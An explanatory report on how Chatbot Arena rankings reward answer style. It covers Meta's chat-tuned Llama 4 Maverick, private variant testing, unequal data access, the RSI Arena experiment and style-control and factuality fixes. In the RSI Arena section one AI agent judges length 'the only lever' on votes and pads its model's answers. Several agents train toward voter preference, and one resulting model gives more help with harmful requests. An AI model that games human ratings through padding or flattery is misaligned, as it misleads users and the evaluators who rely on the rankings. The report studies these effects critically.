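At least one developer has tuned a model for Chatbot Arena. In April 2025 a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation came second on the leaderboard, and observers found that its answers were longer and used more emoji than those of the version Meta released to the public. Other companies have also tested unreleased models on the arena and received large amounts of its data, but it is much less clear what they tuned for, or whether the tuning changed how their models write.

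### Asking unreleased models who made them

Unreleased models appear on the arena under codenames, so Singh and colleagues identified them by asking what they were. Between January and March 2025, their script collected 5,864 battles, about 150 on each day it ran. The script first asked "Who are you?" or requested only the model's name and trainer. The arena discards votes from conversations in which a model reveals its identity, so these battles should not have affected the ranking. As a further precaution, the script then asked a trivial question, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie.

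The answers linked 27 codenames to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that can read images. The researchers found no unreleased models from academic laboratories, and they couldn't identify the makers of 14 other models.

Models can misidentify themselves, as some of the arena's own experimental systems did when they answered that they were ChatGPT. But 17 of the 27 codenamed models named Meta or Llama at least ten times each, so the count is probably close to correct. In its published point-by-point reply to the study, Arena disputed several other figures but not this one.

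The replies to the identity check also show how the variants wrote. Most of Meta's answered in a few words, such as "Llama, trained by Meta." One reply from the variant called Spider ran to about 135 words. It praised "a refreshingly direct question", added "No fluff", and then described the data, computing power and training methods behind the model. One odd reply to a trivial question is weak evidence, and Singh and colleagues did not analyse it, but it suggests that Meta's variants differed in style. Choosing among them could therefore have favoured a particular style.

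### What a developer gains from testing 27 variants

The best of many variants scores above the average one for two reasons. Some variants are lucky, and some really do win more votes. Singh and colleagues estimate that a rating from n votes has a standard error of about 347/√n points, which comes to 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. Suppose the variants also differ in true strength, with a standard deviation of σ. The best of N variants will then score, on average,

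e(N) · √(6.3² + σ²)

points above the average variant. Here e(N) is the expected highest value among N draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 2.0 for 27 draws. The table gives two examples.

| True spread between variants (σ) | Expected gain from the best of 27 | Part due to luck | Part due to winning more votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| 20 points | 42 | 4 | 38 |

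Singh and colleagues and Arena hardly disagree about how many points luck alone can add. For 50 identical variants, the formula gives a gain of 14 points. Singh and colleagues get 18 from an approximation that is slightly too high, and Arena got about 11 from a simulation based on its own data.

They mainly disagree about variants that differ in strength. Singh and colleagues simulated this case and found that testing 20 variants would gain a developer about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper puts the gain at about 100 points from only 10 variants. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, the arena's organisers objected that the result depends entirely on how much Singh and colleagues assumed the variants would differ. They also denied that this part of the gain is a bias, arguing that a benchmark is partly meant to help developers find their best model.

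The second row of the table supports the organisers, because 38 of the 42 points come from a variant that voters really prefer. The other 4 points come from luck and fade as new visitors vote on the model after its release. But "best" only means winning the most votes, and in 2024 one standard deviation of extra length was worth about 43 points. If a developer used the arena to choose between variants that were equally accurate and differed mainly in length, it would end up with a wordy one, and the new votes would confirm the choice.

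Arena first responded to the study by pointing out that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, thought this response missed the most interesting point. He argued that companies have an incentive to game the leaderboard if they can enter dozens of models and keep the lower scores private.

In its longer reply, Arena said that its testing rules had been public since March 2024 and applied to every developer. It said it had helped Cohere, where several of the study's authors work, to test nine unreleased models since January 2025. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the new model's score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. Fresh votes would correct a score that was high by luck, but not one that was high because voters preferred the variant's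 style.

### Who gets the data, and what training on it achieves

Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic received 62.8% of the arena's data, 68 times as much as the leading academic and non-profit laboratories combined. Part of the gap comes from how often the arena shows each model. On some days, a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in 34% of the battles in the researchers' sample, while the highest daily figure for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. Companies also collect more prompts by running more unreleased variants. When Cohere ran three instead of one, its share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

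Arena replied that open models account for 40.9% of battles, and that the researchers had reached 8.8% by leaving out models such as Llama and Gemma. The revised paper separates fully open-source models, at 8.9%, from those whose developers publish only the trained weights, at 29.7%. Together they make 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. Arena also said that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

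Old prompts are useful to developers because visitors submit some of them again. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting near-duplicates. Having the prompts doesn't prove that a company trained on them. Singh and colleagues think companies probably do, but they infer this from the value of a high rank.

To find out how much such training could help, the researchers fine-tuned three copies of a language model with 7 billion parameters. Each copy had the same amount of training, but 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples came from arena battles. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual text. They then compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on the 500 Arena-Hard prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge, and tested it on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic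 and professional subjects.

| Share of arena data | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, a relative gain of 112%. Almost three quarters of the improvement came with the first 30% of arena data. The researchers regard the gain as a low estimate because they did not try to find the best mixture or training settings, and because they believe the large companies have far more arena data than the study used.

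Arena objected that this experiment provides no evidence about Chatbot Arena, because it used a fixed set of prompts and no human votes. The experiment indeed can't show how large the gain would be on Chatbot Arena. But Arena-Hard's prompts come from the arena and its rankings closely match the arena's, so at least some of the improvement would probably carry over to human votes.

Singh and colleagues also read the MMLU results as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model had adapted to the arena without improving in general. The results support this only weakly. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 points with the most arena data and fell further with less, and fine-tuning on conversations wouldn't normally add much academic knowledge.

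The researchers did not measure how long the answers were or how much formatting they contained, which is the more serious gap for the dispute about style. The experiment shows that training on arena data raises scores, at least with an LLM judge, but not what the resulting answers look like. The copies trained on arena data may have become better at the programming and reasoning tasks that make up much of Arena-Hard, picked up a fuller style that the judge rated more highly, or both. When Li and colleagues told a larger Llama model to write in as much detail as possible, its Arena-Hard score rose by nine points, so style could account for part of the 26-point gain. Applying style control to GPT-4o's verdicts would have given some idea of how large that part was.

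### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta launched Llama 4 in early April 2025. In the announcement, which Willison reproduced, Meta praised Maverick's performance relative to its cost and, in the same sentence, gave a Chatbot Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reported that this score put the experimental version second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Techedt (2025), Meta's Llama website described that version as optimised for conversationality. Meta had therefore disclosed that it entered a different model, but only careful readers would have realised that the score was not for the model they could download.

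Several testers soon reported that the downloadable version of Maverick behaved very differently from the one in the arena, even with the standing instructions that Meta recommended (The Decoder, *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, 2025). The arena's organisers responded by publishing more than 2,000 battles involving the experimental version, with prompts, answers and votes. Their accompanying statement, which Willison also reproduced, said that Meta's reading of their policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". They promised to add the downloadable version to the leaderboard and to update their rules.

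Anyone could read the experimental version's answers in the published battles. The Decoder found them consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons, and concluded that Meta had tuned the model for the benchmark. Zvi, who writes a newsletter on AI, quoted a critic who said it was hard to find an answer that didn't open by praising the user's question. Digital Watch reported that the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style. These descriptions are based on reading some of the answers. The Decoder gave no word or emoji counts, so its account doesn't show how much longer the answers were.

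Surge AI, which sells human-labelled data to AI developers, reports that when asked what time it was, the tuned Maverick produced bullet points, bold text and emoji without answering the question. Surge also rechecked 500 arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them, which it offers as proof that voters reward whatever looks impressive. That figure is hard to accept as a description of votes in general, because someone choosing between two answers at random would disagree with the voters about as often. Surge also has a commercial interest in persuading developers that they need its experts instead of a crowd of volunteers.

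By 12 April the downloadable version had entered the leaderboard in 32nd place. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, had earlier blamed uneven results on early technical problems at the services running the new models, which he expected to take several days to fix. Such problems could have made the public version seem worse to testers, but Meta's own explanations suggest that tuning was the main reason for the difference. According to The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*, a spokesperson told reporters that the experimental version was "a chat optimized version we experimented with that also performs well on LMArena".

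In *Mark Zuckerberg*, a podcast interview from April 2025, Patel told Meta's chief executive that Maverick was by then only 35th. Zuckerberg answered that it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version that could be "way at the top", and that the released version had no such tuning. He also said that optimising too much for benchmarks of this kind "has led us astray", because it had not produced the best product, the most usage or the best feedback in Meta's own assistant.

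Zuckerberg admitted unusually clearly that a developer can tune for the arena and that doing so may not please its own users. He had a reason to play down the arena, since his company's model had just done badly on it. He also did not say which method his team had used. It could have trained on arena votes, trained on its own annotators' choices, or picked the most popular of its many variants.

The affair does not show that tuning for the arena changed the answers most people received. If Zuckerberg was right about the released model, the chatty style stayed in the experimental version and harmed those who trusted the ranking. His remark about being led astray suggests that earlier optimisation had affected Meta's assistant, but he didn't say it had made the assistant wordier.

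The policy that LMArena (2025) published in September limits the leaderboard to generally available models. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, Arena claimed that it had always published results only for publicly available models, which is hard to reconcile with the experimental Maverick's second place. A firm rule ensures that people can use the models they see ranked, but it could also lead developers to release chattier models to the public. Meta could keep its chatty model for the arena, whereas a developer who wants the score such a model earns must now release it to everyone.

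### How much of Maverick's rank came from style?

With style control, the experimental version fell only from second place to fifth, while the public version was 32nd. If length and formatting explained the whole difference between the two versions, controlling for them should have brought the experimental version much closer to the public one.

There are several possible reasons why it didn't. Voters may have liked things that style control doesn't measure, such as praise, humour and enthusiasm. Chen and colleagues' control for emoji and tone also lowered the experimental version's rank. The tuning may also have improved the content, for example by making the model better at working out what people wanted from a vague prompt. Or style control's adjustment may have been too small, since weights estimated mostly from ordinary answers may fit an extreme style badly.

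The experimental version scored 1417 points without style control and 1307 with it, but the two scores come from separate regressions, so the 110-point difference doesn't measure how much style contributed to its score.

A direct test would be to give both versions the same prompts and have an editor or another language model rewrite the experimental version's answers in the plain style of the public one, without changing their content. If voters then preferred neither version, style would explain the gap. If the rewritten answers kept most of their lead, Meta's tuning must have improved something besides style.

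### Do other leading models write for votes?

According to The Decoder, other developers probably optimise for the arena in similar ways. The strongest sign is the amount of private testing. One of OpenAI's variants had the codename gpt4o-lmsys-0315a-ev3-text, which includes the name of LMSYS, the organisation that started the arena. OpenAI may have prepared that version for arena voters, or the label may only record where the company was sending it. Google could also have tested ten variants to compare their reasoning, safety or tone.

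The evidence from style control is mixed on whether the top models rank highly because of their style. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost first place on Scale AI's leaderboard when length was controlled for, but ChatGPT stayed first on Chatbot Arena in 2024 even when both length and formatting were.

On Compar:IA, the French arena, GPT-5.3 ranked 47th, but it ranked first once the ranking controlled for style. A company concerned mainly with arena votes would hardly have released it in that form. OpenAI seems to have accepted a style that French voters did not reward, presumably because it suited other users or uses.

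These rankings compare models at one moment, whereas critics claim that answers have grown longer over time. Arena noticed that newer models sounded more emotional, but did not measure how much their tone had changed. Plotting the average length of winning answers in the arena's released battles from 2023 to 2026 would not be enough, because the questions have changed too. Singh and colleagues report that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, and that mathematics, coding and longer conversations became more common. Harder programming questions need longer answers and more code blocks, regardless of who tunes the model.

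General preference training could also have lengthened answers, as it did in experiments that involved no leaderboard. Training reasoning models to work through a problem at length before they reply might lengthen their explanations too, but it doesn't necessarily add formatting, since OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answer in plain text.

Comparing Maverick's two versions rules out most of these alternatives. Both came from the same company at about the same time, so a change in the arena's questions or an industry-wide trend can't explain why their styles differ so much. Ordinary preference training probably can't either. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent set of notes on the models, reports that Meta's normal training for Llama 4 included reinforcement learning and a light round of DPO, so the released version had some preference training without ending up with the style seen in the arena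 battles.

Outsiders can't easily repeat this comparison for Google, OpenAI or Amazon. Singh and colleagues found that the arena removes battles with unreleased models from the data it publishes, and it made an exception for Maverick only after the complaints. With those battles, researchers could check whether the variants each company released were wordier than the ones it dropped. They could also send the same prompts to a company's successive models and count the words, headers and emoji in each answer. This would at least separate changes in the models from changes in the questions.

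## What happens when models are trained on arena votes?

Models trained on arena votes do not always write longer answers. In October 2026, Huang and colleagues gave ten AI agents people's votes on the agents' own models and let the agents retrain those models. Five models then wrote longer answers and five wrote shorter ones, though two of those that wrote shorter answers barely changed. The model that gained most went from a median of 61 tokens per answer to 508.

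The experiment is called RSI Arena, after recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI systems could build better successors to themselves. Every agent started from the same model. The researchers recorded what each agent did, whereas Meta never explained how it had tuned its chatty version of Maverick.

### Two rounds of training

Each agent was a frontier language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, that could download data, write code and run training jobs by itself. All ten started with an NVIDIA base model of about 30 billion parameters, which had never learned to end an answer. In Stage 1, each agent had up to six days, 1,000 hours of GPU time and $300 of credit for model calls. It was told that a better model would earn a higher "bonus" and that people would be among the judges, so its incentives resembled a company's.

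People then compared the ten models in an arena modelled on Chatbot Arena, both at a language-modelling conference in San Francisco and online. Huang and colleagues counted a vote only if the voter had taken long enough to read both answers, and they dropped all votes from any browser whose votes mostly failed this test. They also mixed in battles where one answer was off-topic, and voters passed 100 of these 102 checks. After screening, 1,291 of the 1,685 votes in ordinary battles remained.

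For Stage 2, each agent received the 213 to 276 accepted battles involving its model. It could see the questions, both answers and the vote, but not the other model's name, and nobody told it what patterns the votes contained. It had three more days, 500 GPU-hours and $150 of credit. The new models were then compared in a second arena, which collected 1,319 accepted votes.

Ratings from the two arenas are not directly comparable, because each arena sets the average of its own models at 1,000 points. The researchers therefore entered one unchanged model in both, NVIDIA Instruct, which NVIDIA had trained from the same base. They measured progress by how far each agent's model closed the gap to NVIDIA Instruct. The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, was 207 points behind in the first arena and 35 behind in the second, a gain of 172.

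### What the first voters rewarded

The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes in Stage 1. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. These voters had read both answers, so careless clicking is unlikely to explain the pattern.

However, much of the 72% may come from better models writing more. With style control, the coefficient for length was 0.169, or 29 rating points per standard deviation, with a margin of error that included zero. List items were worth 51 points and bold text 39. In the second arena, length was worth 68 points, list items 39 and bold text nothing.

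These changes don't support strong conclusions. The ratings leave out battles with web search, so the first regression uses only 795 votes, too few to separate the effect of length cleanly from that of the formatting that accompanies it. The combined effect of style was still large. Controlling for style narrowed the gap between the agents' best and worst models from 365 points to 208. It raised the terse DeepSeek-trained model by 91 points and lowered the Astra-trained model by 66 and NVIDIA Instruct by 88, which left those two level at the top.

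### What the agents did with their battles

Nine of the ten agents used their battles to train their models. Four made preference pairs that favoured the answer people had preferred. Another four trained their models to imitate the preferred answers. GPT-6 Astra examined its battles, wrote 76 corrected answers, and trained its model on those. The tenth agent, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, trained its model on the model's own answers to public prompts.

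One agent, which the paper does not name, concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes. To encourage longer replies, it changed its training answers and its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation. Another agent used a reward model to choose prompts and versions of its model. By the agent's own measurement, that reward model agreed with the votes about as well as answer length alone did. Singhal and colleagues had found much the same weakness in the reward models of 2023.

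Agents also found faults that any reader would want fixed, including unfinished answers, needless refusals and repetition. GPT-6 Astra had already listed "often verbose" among its first model's weaknesses, and its second model wrote much shorter answers. GLM-5.3 tried DPO on its battles, dropped it, and then trained its model to imitate 140 preferred answers, each repeated 40 times in the training data. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash repeated the winning answers from its battles 60 times and rewrote its system prompt. Its first model had the lowest rating, so most of those winning answers presumably came from rivals, which nearly always wrote longer answers.

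The table orders the models by how much their median answer grew. The last two columns show how many points each model gained on NVIDIA Instruct. The first of these gives the gain with style control, as Huang and colleagues report it, and the second applies the same calculation to the raw ratings.

| Agent | Use of its battles | Median tokens | Gain, style-controlled | Gain, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
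| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Imitation | 61 → 508 | +172 | +305 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | None | 342 → 460 | +68 | +97 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Imitation | 269 → 375 | +60 | +55 |
| Kimi K3 | Preference pairs | 394 → 468 | −13 | +15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Preference pairs | 358 → 382 | +45 | +48 |
| Step 5 Preview | Imitation | 326 → 322 | +98 | +91 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Preference pairs | 335 → 322 | −14 | −1 |
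| Grok 4.7 | Preference pairs | 454 → 401 | +10 | +7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Imitation | 523 → 414 | +9 | −15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Its own corrections | 519 → 305 | +6 | −72 |

### Did length pay?

Longer answers seem to have helped in the raw ratings. The ten models rank in almost the same order by growth in answer length as by raw rating gain, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. With style control, the correlation falls to about 0.6, which could be chance with so few models.

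With style control, the Astra-trained model stayed level with NVIDIA Instruct, even though its median answer had shrunk by two fifths. Without style control, it lost 72 points relative to the reference and fell behind the DeepSeek-trained model. Huang and colleagues then ran an extra round among these three models. NVIDIA Instruct won 39 of its 65 battles with the Astra-trained model and lost 18, and the DeepSeek-trained model beat it 18 to 10. A developer who cared only about winning votes would have had reason not to shorten the answers.

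The Step-trained model, however, gained 98 points while its answers stayed almost exactly the same length. By its own account, Step 5 Preview built practice exercises from its battles and picked the best of about 75 training runs. The Kimi-trained model gained almost no points, although its answers grew by 19%.

The largest gain is the hardest to interpret. Sixty-one tokens is about 45 words, which is enough for the question about freezing rice. But analysis, explanation and advice made up 45% of the questions in the first arena, and a 45-word analysis will often leave out something the reader needs. (The paper also gives this model's median as 473 characters, or closer to 80 words, perhaps because it counted a different set of battles.) More than a fifth of the model's answers were under 150 characters. The increase from 61 to 508 tokens may have fixed answers that were too short. The experiment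 has no model that went from 508 to 1,000 tokens, where the extra length might have been padding.

Style control removes 133 points of the DeepSeek-trained model's 305-point gain, but the real improvement could be larger or smaller than what remains. The adjustment could be too large if the extra words were useful, or too small for a model whose answers were so unusually short to begin with. Other tests suggest some real progress. The model's score rose from 14.9% to 26.9% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and from 57.9% to 62.7% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. Its score on the science questions of GPQA Diamond fell slightly.

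### Higher ratings without higher test scores

Across all ten models, changes in human rating had no clear relation to changes on benchmarks. Huang and colleagues measure a model's benchmark progress by expressing each score as a share of the distance from the base model's score to NVIDIA Instruct's, then taking the median over 12 benchmarks. The rank correlation between the change in benchmark progress and the style-controlled change in human rating was −0.19. The DeepSeek-trained model gained 172 rating points but only four percentage points of benchmark progress.

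The MiniMax-trained model is an even starker case. It gained 68 rating points but lost 18 percentage points on benchmarks. Most of that loss came from answers that no longer ended in a form automatic scorers can read. On GPQA Diamond, 1,435 of its 1,584 answers lacked the required last line, compared with 80 in Stage 1. The model also gave much more help with harmful requests. Training on votes cannot have caused either change, because MiniMax M3.1 Flash was the one agent that did not train on its battles.

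The correlation of −0.19 is too weak to prove that the agents had improved only the look of their answers. With ten models, the true relation could be moderately positive or negative, and most of these benchmarks test one skill with a fixed answer format. A model that stops breaking off in mid-sentence gets better for its users without necessarily scoring higher in mathematics. In Stage 1, the benchmark that agreed best with the raw human ratings was WildBench, which uses an LLM judge to rate chat answers, with a correlation of 0.95. But the median length of a model's answers also had a correlation of 0.78 with the ratings, so the judge and the voters may both have preferred fuller answers.

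The agents' own tests predicted the votes poorly. Kimi K3 had its new model answer the questions from 24 lost battles again, and a blind comparison favoured eight of the new answers and four of the old ones. MiMo-V2.6-Pro had an LLM judge compare its new and previous models on 34 held-back battles, and the new model won five and lost one. Both new models then fell slightly in the human ratings. Most of these comparisons were ties, so they provided little evidence.

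### How far ten runs can go

Huang and colleagues report that eight of the ten agents narrowed their gap to NVIDIA Instruct, but this count depends heavily on that model's rating. In the first arena, the rating's 95% interval was wide, from 990 to 1,200 points, partly because the model joined only on the third day. An error in that rating moves all ten gains in the same direction. If NVIDIA Instruct had been rated 11 points lower in Stage 1, only five agents would have narrowed the gap.

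The individual gains are uncertain too. If the errors are independent, the published intervals imply a margin of error of roughly 130 to 140 points on each change. The DeepSeek-trained model's gain of 172 points exceeds that margin, but the Step-trained model's gain of 98 does not, which weakens the best example of a gain without extra length. The three models with the lowest style-controlled ratings in Stage 1 were also among the four that gained most. They had the most room to improve, but chance had probably lowered some of their ratings in the first arena, and those ratings would have risen in the second anyway.

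The experiment also can't separate the effect of the votes from that of the extra time, because every agent got both its battles and three more days of training. The MiniMax-trained model's 68 points suggest that an agent could gain a good deal without training on votes, though MiniMax M3.1 Flash could still have read its battles and acted on what it saw. Each agent ran only once, and a second run might have produced quite a different model.

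Visitors asked different questions in the two arenas, which also makes it harder to compare answer lengths between the two stages. NVIDIA Instruct's median length was different in the second arena, although the model had not changed. Small shifts, such as the Gemini-trained model's extra 24 tokens, may therefore have nothing to do with training. The changes in the DeepSeek- and Astra-trained models are far too large for the different questions to explain.

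A better-controlled version of the experiment would give every agent the same three days and the same questions and answers, but some would get no votes, some shuffled votes, and the rest the real votes. If only the agents with real votes lengthened their answers, the votes would be responsible. Sending one fixed set of prompts to every model before and after training would remove the difference in questions.

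### Other training experiments

Other experiments cover parts of the path from votes to longer answers. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) trained small models on pairwise feedback from people and from language models imitating them, and answers grew under both. They averaged 278 characters before this training. Having a reward model pick the best of 16 answers raised the average to 570, and PPO raised it to 637. (The paper gives the last figure in tokens, probably by mistake.)

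How much longer answers become also depends on the training prompts. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, using a reward model to score its answers, and measured their length on AlpacaEval. The starting model averaged 668 tokens. After training, the average was 400 tokens with mathematics prompts, 729 with chat prompts and 665 with a mixture of the two, so only training on chat prompts alone made answers longer. Under style control, the models trained on open-ended prompts lost 2.4 to 2.9 percentage points of their Arena-Hard win rate but stayed in the same order, so length explained part of their scores but not their ranking.

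Given this result, training on the arena's programming and mathematics prompts might not change answer length, while training on its more conversational prompts with the same reward model could increase it.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) used Chatbot Arena votes to test models after training, not to train them. The researchers used DPO to train copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each with a different reward model, and entered them in the arena. They calculated ratings with and without control for length and markdown, which can show whether a reward model produces answers that people like for more than their style.

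*How to Post-Train Text-to-Image Models* (October 2026) describes how Arena trained image generators on 5 million of its own pairwise votes, combined with scores for meeting explicit criteria. One of them, FLUX.2-dev, reached second place on Arena's live leaderboard for images. Votes from an arena can evidently help a model climb that arena's ranking, but this result does not show what votes alone would have done, because the training also used explicit criteria. Nor does it show whether training on votes makes answers longer or more heavily formatted, since images have no equivalent of word or bullet-point counts.

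## Can a leaderboard stop rewarding style?

A leaderboard can remove most of the reward for the style features it measures, such as length and bold text, but developers can still gain from features it doesn't measure. It may also underrate models whose answers are longer because they contain more information. Chatbot Arena made style-controlled ratings its default in May 2025, and Compar:IA also shows them by default. LLM Reference, an independent benchmark tracker, still listed the style-controlled ranking as Chatbot Arena's default at the end of October 2026.

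### What the default covers

LMSYS (2024) introduced style control for length, headers, bold text and lists. In April 2025 Chen and colleagues tested emoji and tone as additional controls, and Arena promised to extend them to every category. LMArena also discussed breaking preference down into tone, helpfulness, formatting and emotional resonance. But the Arena changelog, which runs from July 2025 to late October 2026, lists no new style features, so tone and emoji are probably still not among the default controls.

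Many of the recorded changes in method concern which votes count. In July 2025 Arena strengthened its filter for repeated prompts, which limits how many votes count for each very common prompt and removes about 10% of all votes. Two months later it started dropping votes from people whose voting patterns were statistically abnormal. Neither change alters how the regression treats style, though the limit on common prompts probably removes many bare greetings, where two replies differ mainly in style.

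### What developers can still gain

Style control subtracts the average effect of each feature it covers. By the 2024 estimate, a model whose answers became one standard deviation longer would gain about 43 points in the raw rating and roughly none in the adjusted one. A model can also become more concise without falling in the ranking if its answers still include what voters need, as GPT-6 Astra seems to have done in RSI Arena.

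The adjustment removes the reward for padding but doesn't penalise it. A developer whose model already writes too much therefore has no ranking incentive to shorten its answers.

Developers also keep whatever they gain from features outside the regression. The French votes give a rough idea of how much that could be. With other features held constant, one standard deviation more bold text raised an answer's odds of winning by 11%, or about 18 rating points, and the same increase in vocabulary variety raised them by 16.8%, or about 27 points. Suppose that both figures are true effects, and that a leaderboard controls for bold text but not for vocabulary. A model rated 1200 could then change its style like this:

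| The model's answers | Raw rating | Style-controlled rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary style | 1200 | 1200 |
| More bold text | 1218 | 1200 |
| More varied vocabulary instead | 1227 | 1227 |
| Both | 1245 | 1227 |

Replacing the bold text with a richer vocabulary adds 9 points to the raw rating and 27 to the adjusted one, so style control triples the reward for the change. A developer with limited training time would now spend it on vocabulary.

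How much this matters depends on the feature. Chen and colleagues found only small effects of tone, and Liu (2026) found no effect of flattery. Vocabulary seems to matter more, but varied wording may be a sign of specific content, which voters are right to want. The experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick is more worrying. It still came fifth under style control, possibly because of features that the regression leaves out.

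Tone is also easy to change. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a developer may choose its model's system prompt, so adding a sentence that asks for warmth might be enough. Arena could add each new trick to the regression after noticing it, but developers would benefit until then.

Developers may also be able to find such tricks faster. In July 2026 Arena introduced AutoEval, which gives a new model a provisional score before people have voted on it. The score comes from a reward model trained on millions of Arena votes, and a ranking takes less than an hour. For models released after April 2026, the rank correlation with the human results was above 0.98. That is impressive for ordinary releases, but it doesn't show how well the scores would hold up if developers used them to choose between variants. Arena suggests using the tool to shortlist models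 from a large pool, and a variant that exploits an error in the reward model would have a good chance of making the list. Human votes would later correct its public score, unless the same trick also worked on voters.

### When control takes credit from better answers

Style control can also overcorrect. Suppose that voters care only about useful content, and that each model's longer answers contain more of it. The regression will then give length a positive coefficient, say 43 points per standard deviation, although length itself wins no votes. Now suppose that model A's answers have more useful content than model B's and are one standard deviation longer, and that A wins 54.3% of their battles, a lead of 30 points. Style control subtracts 43 points for length, which puts A 13 points behind.

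Now suppose that voters simply like length and that A pads its answers. The votes and the coefficient could be exactly the same, but this time the adjusted order would be right:

| A's lead over B, in rating points | Voters want only content | Voters like length itself |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rating | +30 | +30 |
| Useful content | +30 | −13 |
| Style-controlled rating | −13 | −13 |

If the truth lies in between, the adjusted order is right only when more than 30 of the 43 points (about 70%) come from length itself, and we can't tell from the votes whether they do.

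A defender of style control could reply that the adjusted rating is meant to show which model would win if both wrote at the same length. In the first case that would be B, because A would have to leave out some of what made its answers better. But somebody choosing between the two models will get A's answers at their usual length.

Zheng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *FlagEval-Arena*, describe what may be a real case. They applied the same four controls to votes from their arena for Chinese users. The models' scores moved closer together, and some wordy or heavily formatted models dropped from the top. But when the researchers read a sample of answers, they noticed that models with good formatting usually also covered more and addressed the user's needs more carefully. Although they give no counts to support this impression, it is what one would expect if the controls were removing some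 deserved credit.

Scale AI also adjusts for loading time, which raises the same doubt. When Scale applied only this control, the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1, which works through a problem before replying, fell from joint second place to seventh. Scale found that thinking versions of Claude beat the ordinary ones on harder prompts, so the control may have removed some credit for better answers as well as any credit for being slow.

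Using one coefficient for every task adds further errors. On Compar:IA, code blocks added about 21 points to an answer when the user wanted code, took away about 11 when the user wanted a piece of writing, and added about 4 across all tasks. A leaderboard that controlled for code blocks with the overall figure would deduct 4 points from a model that used a lot of them. This would leave most of the advantage in place on coding tasks and penalise the model again on writing tasks, where code blocks had already lost it votes. Similarly, bold text won no extra votes in translation, but a single coefficient would still deduct about 18 points from a model that used a lot of it.

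Because the control has a single coefficient, a model that uses formatting only where readers want it will gain more votes than the control deducts. Developers therefore still have a reason to teach their models when to use a list.

Separate coefficients for each task would fit better but would need many more votes. RSI Arena had too few votes to estimate even one set reliably. For web search, Arena went back to raw ratings instead.

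### Checking facts directly

A leaderboard can also look for the errors that good presentation might hide. In July 2026 Arena added a factuality filter, which readers have to switch on. For a random sample of battles, software splits both answers into separate claims and keeps those that a web search could settle. AI search agents then estimate how likely each claim is to be true. The answer with the higher average wins on factuality, and a larger gap counts as a stronger win. The ratings are those that minimise

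(1 − w) × error in predicting votes + w × error in predicting factuality results

with w set at 0.25. At that weight, Arena says, an unreliable model can hardly reach the top, and neither can an accurate one that nobody finds helpful.

Arena checked more than 2 million claims and judged about 87% of those in ordinary chat to be true. Ratings for preference and factuality were only weakly correlated. As w increased, OpenAI's and Grok models mostly rose or stayed level, Claude and Gemini models fell or stayed level, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 fell a long way. Most of the voters' favourites lost points. This doesn't show that they had won because of their style, since adding any criterion only loosely related to voter preference will tend to lower the models that voters ranked highest.

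Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) presents the filter as a more direct way to address the worry behind style control, that people will choose a well-presented answer full of mistakes. The filter has the advantage that models still get credit for clear layout. It also addresses the kind of bias with the best experimental support, in which length and confidence make people overestimate an answer's accuracy.

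However, the filter does nothing to discourage padding and may even encourage it, because it averages over claims. If an answer makes four claims and one is false, 75% are true. Adding four obvious, true statements raises the figure to 87.5% without removing the false claim. Counting false claims instead would avoid this, but it would favour answers that say very little.

### Changing what voters see and say

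An arena could show every answer as plain text, which would remove the disadvantage that o3 and o4-mini seem to have had on Scale's leaderboard. But an answer written as a list would look disjointed without its bullets, putting it at a disadvantage to one written in paragraphs. Voters would also still see which answer was longer.

Randomising the layout in a small share of battles seems more promising, because style control could then subtract the effect measured in that trial instead of the regression's estimate. If a feature were worth 18 points in the regression but 6 in the trial, the leaderboard would deduct 6, and the model would keep its credit for the content that came with the formatting. Visitors would hardly notice, and the raw votes would remain usable. Arena's changelog doesn't mention any such trial.

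Asking voters for more detail has produced mixed results. Zheng and colleagues let people say whether an answer was better or much better. Only 15% of their votes were ties, compared with 36% in a sample from Chatbot Arena. They attribute the difference to the extra buttons, though their users and questions were different too. Counting slight preferences half as much as strong ones hardly changed the ranking, and the votes still don't record why people chose as they did.

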